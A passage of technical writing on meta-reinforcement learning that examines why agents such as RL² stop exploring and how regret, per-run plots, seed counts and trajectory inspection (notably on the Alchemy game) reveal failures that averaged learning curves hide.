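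This result is more encouraging for RL² than the one from Norman and Clune's bandit, where four of five runs settled on the safe arm. Both bandits are deceptive, but Lange and Sprekeler's agents had one uncertain arm to learn about instead of nine. Their training also rewarded random choices heavily at first and gradually reduced that reward, which Lange and Sprekeler found to be crucial. The early random choices would have given the agents practice at using information before they became cautious, though the researchers didn't test this explanation.

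### Two stable answers near the boundary

The reported amounts of exploration are averages over five training runs, which can hide differences between networks. Lange and Sprekeler therefore trained 1,000 networks near the boundary between the regimes. Some learned, but others never explored, even though learning was optimal there.

Their explanation is that the expected reward has several local maxima, each corresponding to a different strategy. Which one a network reaches depends on the task and on its starting weights. The middle row of the table shows this pattern. Nine exploratory pulls earn 3.4, but one pull loses 0.7 and two lose 0.1. An agent that never explores would therefore lose reward by exploring slightly more but gain by exploring a lot more.

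Norman and Clune trace fixation to poor exploitation early in training. But the table is calculated for an agent that uses the evidence perfectly, and a small amount of exploration still loses reward, because one or two noisy pulls aren't enough to justify switching arms. Good exploitation may therefore not be enough to free an agent from this optimum. An agent stuck there loses little reward near the boundary, where the two strategies earn similar totals. At a noise level of 2 it would lose a lot, but even a single exploratory pull increases total reward at that level, so this obstacle disappears.

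The 1,000 networks also show why behaviour alone isn't enough for a diagnosis. Never exploring is the best policy only on one side of the boundary, so two networks can behave identically even though only one has found the best policy.

### Longer lifetimes in a grid world

In a bandit task, the agent has only one thing to find out. Lange and Sprekeler trained RL² agents in a 6-by-6 grid with three hidden objects to see whether lifetime matters in the same way when an agent must search a space. The least valuable object was always in the same place, the medium one could be in any of five places, and the most valuable could be in any of 11 places along the far edges. Each time the agent reached an object, it collected the reward and returned to its starting corner. The objects did not move during the agent's lifetime.

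Agents trained with short lifetimes repeatedly walked to the small, safe reward. With longer lifetimes, agents first searched for the medium object, and with the longest they searched for the most valuable one. After finding it, they returned to it by a more direct route. They also switched to the small reward near the end, when too little time remained to reach the distant one. The results are good evidence that exploration increases with lifetime, but they don't establish that each agent explored the right amount, because the bandit formula doesn't cover these grids.

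The researchers also tested agents with more or less time than they had trained with, and reward per step fell as the mismatch grew. An agent trained on ten-step lifetimes learns a policy suited to them. When given 100 steps, it keeps collecting the small reward and never discovers a larger one, which looks like fixation. Lange and Sprekeler point out that this creates a difficulty for robots. Engineers may want a controller to adapt within a few trials, to avoid damaging the machine, but training for a short horizon favours policies that explore too little to find the best behaviour.

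### Regret as the standard

Fixation is a failure only if the agent earns less than it could have earned on that task distribution, with that horizon and that memory. Regret measures the shortfall. For a policy π, it is

Regret(π) = max J(π′) − J(π)

where J is the expected total reward over the whole horizon, averaged over the task distribution. The maximum covers every policy π′ that has the same memory and, like π, starts without knowing which task it faces. A policy that never explores has zero regret if no such policy earns more.

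Researchers often use a stricter measure. In *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022) define regret on a task as the return of the best policy for that task minus the agent's average return per episode. Even a perfect learner falls short by this measure, because it is compared with an agent that already knows the task, and learning the task takes time. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing driver who must brake a few times to learn how slippery the track is. Braking lengthens the first race, but it is part of the best strategy for a driver who doesn't know the track.

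In Lange and Sprekeler's bandit, whether an agent that always pulls the safe arm appears faulty depends on which policy it is compared with. With σ_p at 2 and 100 pulls, a player who knew μ would earn 39.6 on average, whatever the noise. The agent earns 0, so its shortfall is 39.6 in both the low-noise and the high-noise bandit. Compared with the best policy that has to learn μ for itself, its regret is about 27 when the noise is 2 and zero when the noise is 40, so better training could improve the agent only in the low-noise bandit.

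Comparing an agent with one that already knows the task still gives an upper limit on the value of exploring. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) traces this idea to work from 1998 that bounded the value of exploring by the expected gain from learning the truth outright. If knowing the task would add almost nothing, an agent can't be losing much by failing to explore. A large gain doesn't settle whether the agent should explore, since the information may take too long to obtain or require giving up too much reward.

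The definition should also account for memory. An agent with very short memory, like the cut-down version that Rentschler and Roberts tested, may have zero regret compared with the best policy its design allows and still earn much less reward than a redesigned agent would.

For simple tasks, researchers can compute the best achievable return exactly. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, chose six kinds of task partly for this reason. One is an "oracle bandit" with 11 arms. Among the first ten, one arm pays 5 and the rest pay 1. The eleventh pays at most 1, but the size of its payment identifies the arm that pays 5. A blind pull of an ordinary arm earns 1.4 on average, while the informative arm earns only 0.55 if all ten positions are equally likely. An agent with only one pull should therefore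 ignore the informative arm. If it has two pulls, it should pull the informative arm first and then the arm that pays 5, which earns 5.55 on average, compared with 3.2 for using both pulls on ordinary arms.

Kuo and colleagues found that plain RL² struggled in tasks that required this sort of information seeking, while an agent with an added module trained to predict upcoming observations and rewards learned the optimal policy. The researchers knew the best achievable return, and another learned agent reached it, so they could attribute RL²'s shortfall to how it learned rather than to the difficulty of the task.

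Calculating regret exactly is impractical for most larger tasks. Some benchmarks instead supply a near-optimal reference agent, such as the ideal observer for Alchemy, a game about discovering how potions change stones. If there is no reference agent but another agent with the same horizon, memory and starting information scores higher, regret is at least the difference between their scores. Regret may still be large if nobody has found a better agent, because every method tried so far could be stuck on the same suboptimal strategy.

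### When the test tasks come from a wider distribution

Regret also depends on which tasks the average covers, so a policy can have almost no regret on its training tasks and a lot on slightly different ones. Ajay and colleagues studied this in four simulated robotics settings. In one, a four-legged robot called Ant had to find a target it couldn't see. It had two episodes of 200 steps to search and return. It received a reward of 1 when it came close to the target and nothing before that.

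During training, the target lay in a random direction at a distance between 0 and 0.5 from the centre. The researchers then tested the robot on targets in a series of rings farther out, from 0.5–0.55 to 0.65–0.7. The outermost targets were only 40% farther away than the most distant training targets, but the disc that contained them had nearly twice the area. The other settings changed in similar ways:

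| Setting | What varied between tasks | Training range | Farthest test range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant navigation | Distance to target | 0–0.5 | 0.65–0.7 |
| Wind navigation | Wind speed | 0–0.05 | 0.08–0.09 |
| Object localization | Distance to object | 0–0.1 | 0.18–0.2 |
| Block push | Distance to target | 0–0.5 | 0.9–1.0 |

RL², VariBAD and HyperX all did worse as the test tasks moved farther outside the training range. Ajay and colleagues describe agents that explore effectively on training tasks but fail "catastrophically" when the targets are slightly farther away.

 

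Each method had four training runs. The researchers also gave each trained agent 250 further trials on the new tasks, but performance barely changed. The original training lasted 37,500 trials, so the agents might have recovered with much more practice.

The distant targets were not too hard to find. In a simpler version with a point-like robot, one variant of DiAMetR, the paper's own method, succeeded almost every time in every ring. DiAMetR trains several policies on imagined task distributions that differ increasingly from the real one, then uses the 250 trials to choose among them.

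HyperX failed despite its bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. Ajay and colleagues explain that it still learns to do well only on the training tasks, so visiting states farther out didn't teach it to search there.

A simplified model shows why good training can produce this result. Suppose each task has one goal, and the agent searches by ending each episode at a randomly chosen place until it finds the goal. If the goal is at place g and the agent ends there with probability d(g), it needs 1/d(g) episodes on average to find it. Ajay and colleagues use this number as the regret and prove that the best search visits each place in proportion to the square root of the probability that the goal is there.

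Suppose there are 100 places, with 98% of training goals spread evenly over 50 of them and 2% spread evenly over the other 50. The best search takes about 57 episodes on average to find a goal in the common half and 400 to find one in the rare half. If training never puts a goal in the rare half, the best search never goes there, so its regret on a goal there is infinite. A real agent could notice that its usual places were empty and look elsewhere, but training would not have rewarded it for learning to do so.

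Searching more widely can also hurt performance. When Ajay and colleagues always used a policy trained for a very wide range of tasks, it did worse on tasks close to the original ones. An agent that ignores distant places may therefore be right for its training distribution, and making it search them would raise its regret on those tasks. The remedy for such an agent is to train it on the tasks it will face, whereas a fixated agent needs a change in how it learns its existing tasks.

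Poor results on unfamiliar tasks can have causes other than poor exploration. *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) examined how several methods represent the task internally when Ant's goals lie outside the training range. VariBAD and two related methods told the training goals apart but scattered the unfamiliar ones or got their directions wrong. An agent with this problem could gather the right information and still misread it. Misreading the task and exploring poorly can also reinforce each other, because a meta-RL agent's data come from its own behaviour, as *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) emphasises. An agent that misidentifies the task will search in the wrong places and so find little evidence to correct its mistake.

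## Why steady, low-variance curves can hide the failure

An agent that always pulls the safe arm in Norman and Clune's bandit earns exactly 50 in every trial. Once it has learned this, its learning curve is flat and shows no spread. The curve looks like successful, reliable training to a reader who doesn't know that 50 is a poor score on this bandit.

### What a learning curve averages over

A learning curve plots an agent's score against its amount of training. In meta-RL, each point is usually the total reward from all the episodes in a trial, averaged over many tasks and several training runs with different seeds. Norman and Clune trained each method with five seeds and tested every trained agent on at least 1,000 newly drawn tasks.

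A curve that totals reward over episodes and averages it over tasks and seeds loses information that could reveal fixation. The total doesn't show whether reward rose during the trial, as it should if the agent learned something useful. The average over tasks doesn't show whether the agent behaves differently in different tasks, and the average over seeds can mix runs that explore with runs that never do.

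The shaded band around a curve usually reflects only the variation between runs, after all other averaging. It may show the standard deviation, the standard error of the mean or a 95% confidence interval. With five runs, the standard error is less than half the standard deviation, so the choice of band alone can make the same results look twice as steady. Standard errors and confidence intervals describe how precisely the mean is known, so they shrink as researchers add runs, even if half of those runs fail.

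A curve can rise because the agent is exploring less. In the treasure rooms, RL²'s score climbed almost immediately from the random agent's −5.5 to about zero because the agent learned to stand still. The score then leveled off, so the curve looked like one from successful training. HyperX's curve rose slowly throughout training, as if the agent were gradually mastering the task. Norman and Clune attribute this rise to HyperX's shrinking exploration bonus, which led the agent to move less and hit fewer traps.

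### Where the spread comes from

Let G be the total reward from one trial, in which an agent from training run s faces task m. The law of total variance splits the variance of G into three parts:

Var(G) = E[ Var(G | s, m) ] + E[ Var( E[G | s, m] | s ) ] + Var( E[G | s] )

From left to right, these are the within-task spread (how much reward varies by chance when the same agent repeats the same task), the between-task spread (how much one agent's average reward varies from task to task), and the between-run spread (how much the overall average reward varies from one trained agent to another).

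All three measures of spread are zero for agents that always pull the safe arm. That arm gives the same reward on every pull and in every bandit, so every run that learns to always pull it gets the same total. The measures are also zero for the agents that spun in place in Ray Maze. Low spread therefore shows that an agent is consistent, but not whether it performs well.

A good agent usually has a large between-task spread, because some tasks offer more reward than others. For the bandit, the between-task spread is easy to calculate for three simple agents:

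| Agent | Average total reward | Standard deviation between bandits |
|---|---|---|
| Always pulls the safe arm | 50 | 0 |
| Pulls arms at random | 5 | 30 |
| Knows the best arm from the start | 149 | 59 |

The steadiest agent ranks in the middle on reward, and the best agent varies the most. The bands on published reward curves don't show this difference in variability. Averaging over 2,000 bandits, as Norman and Clune did for RL², reduces a standard deviation of 59 to about 1.3, so the bands mostly show the spread between runs.

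In Ray Maze, the best possible policy looks even less steady. It earns 4 in the 30% of mazes where the first goal location it tries is a treasure, 2 in the 21% where only the second is, and −2 in the remaining 49%. It averages 0.64, with a standard deviation of about 2.7. An agent that spins in place earns more than this policy in almost half of all mazes, but less on average.

The same pattern appears in ordinary reinforcement learning. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite the code of learning algorithms and compared the results with the originals. In the MountainCar test, a weak car must rock back and forth to build enough speed to climb a hill. The original algorithm scored −200.0 ± 0.0 over ten seeds, the lowest possible score. The rewritten one reached the goal in eight of ten runs, so its score was higher but more varied, at −144.9 ± 29.2.

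### What lies behind 56.1 ± 12.2

Norman and Clune report RL²'s score on the deceptive bandit as 56.1 ± 12.2, a mean and standard deviation over five runs. They also state that four of the runs earned exactly 50, which is enough to recover the fifth:

5 × 56.1 − 4 × 50 = 80.5

The standard deviation confirms it. Four runs lie 6.1 below the mean and one lies 24.4 above it, so

√[ (4 × 6.1² + 24.4²) / 5 ] = 12.2

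No run scored close to the mean of 56.1. The band of one standard deviation around the mean runs from 43.9 to 68.3. It includes scores below 50, which no run had, and leaves out the only run that learned to do better than the safe arm.

Very different results would produce the same summary. Five runs that scored 38.9, 47.5, 56.1, 64.7 and 73.3 would also have a mean of 56.1 and a standard deviation of 12.2. With those scores, the agents would vary in skill, two would be worse than the safe arm, and a researcher might reasonably respond by tuning the method. In the real results, four agents had stopped exploring and one hadn't, so the researcher should instead find out why that one kept exploring.

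A reader can sometimes detect this pattern from the summary statistics alone. If four runs out of five share a score and one does better, the standard deviation is twice the distance from the shared score to the mean. Here that distance is 6.1, which gives a standard deviation of 12.2. The reader must already suspect what the shared score is, which is one reason to work out what an agent would earn without exploring.

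Norman and Clune plotted every run as its own line rather than relying on the summary, partly to show that several RL² runs had earned exactly the same reward. They also listed the median, which is 50.

### How a handful of runs can mislead

Suppose that in 80% of a method's training runs, the agent settles on one reward and stops exploring. The probability that this happens in all five runs of an experiment is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In that case, a researcher would report 50 ± 0, which looks more reliable than 56.1 ± 12.2 even though the method and its failure rate are the same.

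Fixation is harder to detect when only a minority of runs fall into the trap. If 20% of runs fail, a set of five will include no failures about 33% of the time, and the researcher will have no reason to look for any. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 14 runs. Five healthy runs rule out only failure rates above about 45%, at the usual 5% significance level. RL²'s four failures in five runs are compatible with a true failure rate from about 28% to more than 99%.

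Li and colleagues encountered this on MountainCar, where a run either reaches the goal or fails completely. They first tested the rewritten algorithm with three seeds, two of which failed, and reported a mean of −178.6. If the true failure rate is 20%, at least two of three seeds would fail about one time in ten. They switched to ten seeds for this task, but most of their other results still use three. On the robot task pick-place, three seeds of one algorithm scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9, which they report as 964.7 ± 1,359.5.

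Small samples also give poor estimates when outcomes vary more smoothly. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, ran 20 seeds on each of eight environments and measured how the 95% confidence interval narrowed with more seeds. On average, the interval was about ±90% of the mean score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. With three seeds, the competing methods' intervals overlapped for most of training, so it was unclear which method was better.

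A standard power calculation gives the number of runs needed to detect a difference Δ between two methods:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / Δ²

Here n is the number of runs per method, σ is the standard deviation between runs, and the two constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies this calculation to a measured σ of 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points then requires 16 runs per method, and detecting a gain of 2 points requires about 99. The guide warns against using the variation between checkpoints of a single run as σ. A run's curve may be steady and still end far from where the next run would.

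The formula can fail badly for fixation because σ has to be estimated from runs. If the first five runs all settle on the safe arm, the estimate of σ is zero, and the formula implies that no more runs are needed.

Testing one trained agent more thoroughly doesn't solve the problem. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with the same reward and measured one behavioural effect in each run. The estimates were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant compared with that run's own controls, but the second had the opposite sign from the other two.

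### Training statistics that missed a failure

Two studies from 2026 compared training statistics with how the trained agents behaved. They show that a healthy training record can be a poor guide to an individual agent's behavior. Neither studied meta-learners, so they are not evidence about how often meta-learners stop exploring.

In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, Dash (2026) trained small networks to walk to any requested square on an 8-by-8 grid. An agent received a reward of 1 if it reached the goal within 16 steps and nothing otherwise. The main setting had 20 seeds with 500 training episodes each. Dash then turned off random exploration and tested each agent on all 4,032 combinations of start and goal.

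The averages matched well. Agents succeeded 44% of the time in their last 100 training episodes, and 44% of the time in the full test. Individual agents, however, ranged from 26% to 67% in the test. Two of them had nearly the same training record:

| | Success over all training | Success in last 100 episodes | Success in full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 16 | 39% | 53% | 67% |
| Seed 11 | 41% | 49% | 26% |

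Training success partly predicted test success. Across the 20 seeds, the correlation between success in the last 100 training episodes and test success comes to about 0.45, so training success accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in test success. Part of the mismatch is probably sampling noise, since 100 episodes cover few of the possible combinations. The agents also made occasional random moves late in training, which could have freed them from loops that trapped them in the test. Dash didn't measure how much either factor contributed.

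Success also varied greatly between goals for the same agent. One agent reached the square (3,4) from every start, did poorly on the nearby square (4,3), and never reached (7,3). In 54% of the agent-goal combinations across all the settings Dash tried, at least half of the grid led to a single dead end or loop away from the goal.

Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, studied a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. They trained it on 750 of the 872 episodes they recorded of people playing LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft gently. A planner then flew the lander by simulating possible actions in the world model and choosing the best. They saved the model 100 times during training and tested each version in 20 real episodes.

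In one run, the smoothed score peaked at 153 about three-fifths of the way through training and later collapsed, while the validation loss (prediction error on recorded episodes held back from training) kept improving. Five of eight seeds run with identical code collapsed. One seed collapsed on one type of graphics card, ending at about −32, but finished at about 158 on another. Among five of the runs that Smolyanskiy and Shock compared, the one with the worst late validation loss had by far the best final score.

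They then looked for a warning sign that didn't require flying the lander. They screened 108 summaries of 27 measurements, and none passed a test that corrected for the number of candidates. The best one had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the outcome on the original runs, but −0.17 and −0.09 with two measures of the outcome on 12 new runs. An earlier version of the paper had claimed, based on a single run, that a measure they had devised could predict collapse. They withdrew the claim after testing more runs, in which the correlation between that measure and the score ranged from −0.71 to +0.79.

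In both studies, directly testing the trained agent exposed the failure. Fixation can be harder to see because the agent may earn the same modest reward in testing as in training. A test score reveals the problem only if the researcher knows what a better agent would have earned.

### What to report, and what each part catches

Plotting every run separately is the simplest remedy, and it shows a split like the one in RL²'s results. If there are too many runs to plot, a table can list their scores. *MLToolBench* (2026), a study of agents that build machine-learning systems, lists its baseline scores of 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%, which it summarises as 47.9 ± 1.0. It also states that the ± is the sample standard deviation between training runs, and that test results were not used to choose seeds or checkpoints. Three seeds are still few, but readers can see the score for each.

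Reward at each step or episode within a trial shows whether an agent gives up reward early and earns more later. On the deceptive bandit, the fixated RL² runs earn 0.5 on every pull. First-Explore's average reward starts close to zero and jumps to near the best possible after about ten pulls. In Ray Maze, its cumulative reward falls well below zero before it rises. An early dip followed by a lasting gain is good evidence that the agent used what it found. A flat line doesn't prove fixation, because an agent that had nothing to learn could also produce one.

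Results for each task show failures that an overall average hides. In *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026) continued training a robot-control model on seven tasks at once. They counted a task as collapsed when its success rate fell below half its starting value. One run averaged 47% success over its last five evaluations, down from 65% at the start, which might look like a decline across all tasks. On its final evaluation, four of the seven tasks had collapsed. In another run, six tasks collapsed while the seventh improved.

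Much of current practice for larger comparisons comes from Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small samples of runs to see how much published comparisons could vary by chance. Three to ten runs were typical, but reliable comparisons of median scores needed 50 to 100. They recommended interval estimates, plots of the full distribution of scores, and the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest.

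Their distribution plot, called a performance profile, shows the share of runs that score above each possible value τ. For a single task with N runs, it is

F(τ) = (number of runs with a score above τ) / N

For RL² on the deceptive bandit, F is 100% up to just below 50, drops to 20% at 50, and reaches zero at 80.5. A drop that steep means that many runs earned the same score, in this case 50.

The interquartile mean is less suitable for detecting fixation. Agarwal and colleagues chose it because a few unusual runs barely affect it, but here an unusual run may be the failure. For the five RL² runs it is 50, which describes the typical run fairly. If four runs scored 127 and the fifth settled on the safe arm, the interquartile mean would be 127, because it discards the failed run's score. The ordinary mean would at least fall to about 112.

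Bootstrap intervals can also mislead when there are few runs. They are calculated by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing runs and recalculating the mean. A third of the samples drawn from RL²'s five runs would contain only 50s, and the 95% interval would run from 50 to about 68, with its upper end below the best run's score. When Agarwal and colleagues pooled results across many games, they found that such intervals were too narrow with three runs but worked well with ten. Norman and Clune had only five runs, so they avoided these intervals.

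Reference lines on a graph reveal when every run fails in the same way. The graph should show the scores of an agent that acts at random, the best agent that ignores what it learns during the trial, and an agent close to the best achievable. The second agent always pulls the safe arm in the bandit, stands still in the treasure rooms and spins in Ray Maze. The table compares RL² with First-Explore, the best learned agent on these tasks, with zero on the scale set first at the random agent's score and then at the second agent's.

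| Task | Random | Fixed choice | RL² | First-Explore | RL² on a scale from random to First-Explore | RL² on a scale from fixed choice to First-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive bandit | 5.2 | 50 | 56.1 | 127.7 | 42% | 8% |
| Treasure rooms | −5.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 76% | 10% |
| Ray Maze | −0.23 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 33% | 0% |

If a random agent were the only lower baseline, RL² would appear to achieve three-quarters of what is possible in the treasure rooms, even though almost all of that comes from standing still.

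The upper line is needed to show whether an agent that matches the fixed choice could earn more. In the noisiest version of Lange and Sprekeler's bandit, it could not, because the best agent never explores and the middle and upper lines coincide. When the upper line is above the middle one, an agent that only matches the fixed choice is earning less than it could.

Poorly chosen endpoints for a scale can mislead in the same way as missing lines. Li and colleagues put all their tasks on a common scale, where the worst possible MountainCar score of −200 became 0.908 and the algorithm that solved the task in most runs scored 0.937. They noticed the problem and based their conclusion on the number of runs that reached the goal rather than on the scaled scores.

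### When wide spread is a bad sign

High variance is not evidence of healthy exploration either. An agent that pulls arms at random has a large between-task spread and earns very little. Differences between runs can also mean that training is unstable, as in the robot experiment by Yardımcı and Çoğurcu. They compared three ways of setting the random noise that makes the robot try different movements, with three seeds each. Under fixed noise, the runs ended at 32%, 47% and 51% success, all below the 65% they started at.

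Repeated tests of the same trained model had a standard deviation of at most 3.75 percentage points, while the three runs spanned more than 19, so most of the difference between runs must have arisen during training. The paper's own method, which adjusts the noise according to how unfamiliar and uncertain the situation is, gave much steadier results of 56%, 59% and 59%, which were better than those with fixed noise but still below the starting point. With three seeds per method, the exact test of how many runs lost tasks could not have produced a p-value below 0.10, however clear the difference.

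Variation in reward is easier to interpret when its source is known. Testing the same agent repeatedly on the same task measures luck, testing it on different tasks shows whether its reward depends on the task, and training it again shows whether the method is stable. A successful explorer's reward would typically have a high average, vary between tasks and stay similar from one training run to the next. Similar scores can still come from different behaviour. On the bandit where exploring was free, First-Explore's five runs had a standard deviation of only 0.7 around a mean of 128.4, although they settled on different numbers of exploratory pulls.

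## What inspecting trajectories reveals

To tell apart two agents with similar scores, a researcher has to inspect their trajectories, the records of their states, actions and rewards. For a meta-learner, the researcher needs the whole trial, with its episodes in order, because whether an action counts as exploration depends on what the agent has already seen. An agent that opens a cupboard for the first time may be searching. If it opens the same empty cupboard again in the sixth episode, it has either lost the information that the cupboard is empty or never used it.

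For each step, the log should record the state, action, reward and episode number, along with what the agent had seen so far in the trial, such as the places it had visited and the rewards it had found. It should also include the hidden facts of the task, such as where the unfound rewards were, which researchers can easily forget to save because the agent never receives them. Without this information, a viewer can't tell whether the agent missed a better reward or there was none to find.

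### A game with hidden rules

*Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) gives a detailed example of this kind of inspection. The DeepMind team built a video game, also called Alchemy, trained two strong agents on it, and investigated why both played badly.

In each round of the game, the player has three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron. A stone is worth −3, −1, 1 or 15 points, and it scores only if the player drops it into the cauldron. Dipping a stone in a potion uses up the potion and may change the stone's size, colour or shape, and therefore its value. Hidden rules, called the chemistry, determine what each potion does. Every round brings new stones and potions, but the chemistry changes only when a new game begins, after ten rounds. A game corresponds to a trial and a round to an episode, but Wang and colleagues call a game an episode and a round a trial.

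The 167,424 possible chemistries share a common structure. Only eight kinds of stone can occur in a game, and they correspond to the corners of a cube. Each potion colour moves stones along parallel edges of the cube, always in the same direction. The colours come in fixed pairs with opposite effects, so a player who sees a red potion shrink a stone knows that green potions make stones larger. Some edges may be missing, in which case a potion has no effect on certain stones and the player may need a longer route to 15 points. A meta-learner should learn this structure in the outer loop and use it in the inner loop to work out each new chemistry from a few experiments.

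The two agents were VMPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm paired with a transformer for memory, and IMPALA, paired with a recurrent network. After training, the researchers froze the weights and tested each agent on 1,000 new games. They also wrote three players by hand:

| Player | Average score per game |
|---|---|
| Oracle, which knows the chemistry from the start | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer, which has to work it out | 284.4 |
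| VMPO | 156.2 |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 |
| IMPALA | 140.2 |

The random heuristic, which has no memory, picks a stone and dips it in random potions until the stone is worth 15, then drops it in the cauldron and starts on another. The ideal observer tracks every chemistry consistent with what it has seen and searches for the actions with the highest expected reward by the end of the round. It is only near-optimal because it doesn't plan across rounds, which would take too much computation. VMPO's score was about 8% of the way from the random heuristic's to the ideal observer's.

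The oracle beat the ideal observer by only about 4 points, so a good player loses almost nothing by having to discover the rules. Dipping stones at random also earns a fair amount, because some of them reach 15 by luck. Alchemy therefore lacks the property that made Norman and Clune's tasks deceptive. During training, an agent has no reason to avoid the potions, even if it can't yet learn from them.

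### Testing an impression

The full game is in 3D, so an agent might score badly because it can't see or steer well enough. Wang and colleagues ruled this out with a symbolic version, which gives the agent a list of the stones and potions and lets it choose a stone and a container directly. VMPO scored 155.4 on this version, no better than in 3D.

They then inspected trajectories from the symbolic game. VMPO seemed to dip stones more or less at random until one happened to become valuable, much as the random heuristic does. This was an informal impression, so they looked for measurements that could contradict it.

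The simplest measure was the number of potions used in each round. A player who is learning the rules should need fewer as the game goes on, and the ideal observer used fewer in the tenth round than in the first. VMPO used more than the ideal observer in the first round, and its use had not fallen by the last. The kinds of action showed the same difference. In the first round, many of the ideal observer's dips had no effect, as happens when a player tests potions, but later nearly all of them changed a stone's value. VMPO's mix of actions was similar in the first and last rounds.

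These counts fit an agent that never gathers the information it needs, but they also fit one that gathers it and doesn't use it. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues measured how much uncertainty about the chemistry remained after the agent's actions. If N chemistries are still consistent with everything that has happened in the game, the remaining uncertainty is

H = log N

H is about 17.4 bits when all 167,424 chemistries are possible and zero when only one is left. N comes from the ideal observer's reasoning, so H describes what a perfect reasoner could conclude from the agent's trajectory, which may differ from what the agent concluded.

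A perfect reasoner watching VMPO play Alchemy would have learned the rules of the chemistry from its actions, but VMPO didn't use that information when it chose potions. It therefore failed because it didn't use what it found, not because it didn't explore. In the earlier formula, where an agent explores with probability e and uses what it finds with probability p, VMPO had a high e and a very low p, while the agents that stood still in the treasure rooms had an e close to zero. Both kinds of agent earn about as much in the last episode as in the first, so a reward curve wouldn't distinguish them. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states might help an agent that stands still, but it would make little sense for one that already produces all the evidence it needs.

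Wang and colleagues also tested whether VMPO used one particular regularity, the pairing of potion colours. They wrote two policies that each maintain beliefs about the chemistry, look one step ahead and prefer actions that leave more valuable stones. One knows that potions come in opposite pairs and the other doesn't. The researchers then compared how well each policy predicted an agent's actual choices. A standard way to score such a prediction is to add up the logarithm of the probability that the policy π gave to each action the agent took:

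log L(π) = Σₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Here aₜ is the action at step t and hₜ is everything that happened in the game before that step. The policy with the higher total fits better. The policy that knew about the pairs fit the ideal observer better, while the other fit VMPO better.

This is good evidence that VMPO made no use of the pairs, but it doesn't mean that the agent followed the simpler policy. Comparing two models shows only which one fits better, and the simpler policy was also the better fit for the random heuristic, which has no beliefs about the chemistry.

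### Supplying what the agent lacked

In the last set of tests, Wang and colleagues gave agents extra information to find the source of the fault. They first trained new VMPO agents on the symbolic game with the true chemistry added to their inputs. These agents scored close to the ideal observer, so the same design could plan well once it had the rules. In another version, the extra input was the set of chemistries still possible given the game so far. These agents scored somewhat lower but still far above the original agents, used fewer potions by the last round, and behaved in line with the policy that accounted for the pairs.

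The original agent failed to turn its record of past dips into a description of the rules, and the extra input did this step for the agents that received it. This evidence is indirect because each extra input required new training. It shows what the design can learn with help, but not what the original network had stored.

In 3D, the same extra inputs helped less. They helped much more when the agent also received the symbolic list of stones and potions, although that list alone changed nothing. The 3D agent apparently also had trouble connecting facts about the chemistry to the objects it saw.

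In these tests, the agents that received the true chemistry did not reduce their potion use between the first and last rounds, because they played efficiently from the start. An agent that learns nothing can also have a flat potion count, and only the score distinguishes the two.

### Later agents on the same game

VMPO's score comes from a 2021 agent, and other agents have since done much better. In *How to Learn and Represent Abstractions*, AlKhamissi, Srinivasan and colleagues (2021) reached 272.85 on the symbolic game with a much smaller agent. That score covers more than 90% of the distance from the random heuristic to the ideal observer. They had changed how the agent receives information and acts, so that it chooses a potion by colour. In the original game, the agent chooses a potion by its position in a list, and position 3 may hold a pink potion in one round and an orange one in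 the next.

Restoring the original way of choosing, by position, lowered the score to about 156, almost exactly VMPO's. Preventing the agent from storing anything in its memory of past events then left the score unchanged, whereas the same change cut the score from 272.85 to 168.88 when the agent chose by colour. Blocking memory is a simple test that other researchers could copy, since an agent that scores equally well without its memory wasn't benefiting from it. Here the results also suggest that the agent failed because, when it must pick a position, it has trouble relating what it learned about a colour to the choice in front of it.

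AlKhamissi and colleagues also counted actions that the agent should have known were useless. If a red potion has already turned a round stone pointed, for example, the agent should never dip a pointed stone in red. The ideal observer made no such mistakes. Their agent made far fewer than the random heuristic, but it still made many that it could have avoided by using the cube's parallel edges or the potion pairs. Whether a dip counts as a mistake depends on what the agent had seen earlier, so this test would be impossible with a log that held only states and actions.

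A different approach separates knowledge from planning. In *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers (2022) trained a network on a million games of random play to predict the results of actions. A planner then used the network to simulate possible futures before each move. The agent scored 251.5 when the planner expanded its search tree 10,000 times per move, but with 100 expansions and the same learned model it scored 79.3, well below the random heuristic. An agent with a good model of the game can therefore still play terribly if it can't use that model to plan well.

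Language models can also play Alchemy as a text game. *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, 2024) tested four of them, in a version of the paper that includes models from 2025. Without hints or other aids, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini beat the random heuristic, but no model improved significantly from the first round to the last five. Gemini's scores stayed flat because it learned enough in the first round to do well from then on, while the other models started low and stayed low.

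### A loop that the reward paid for

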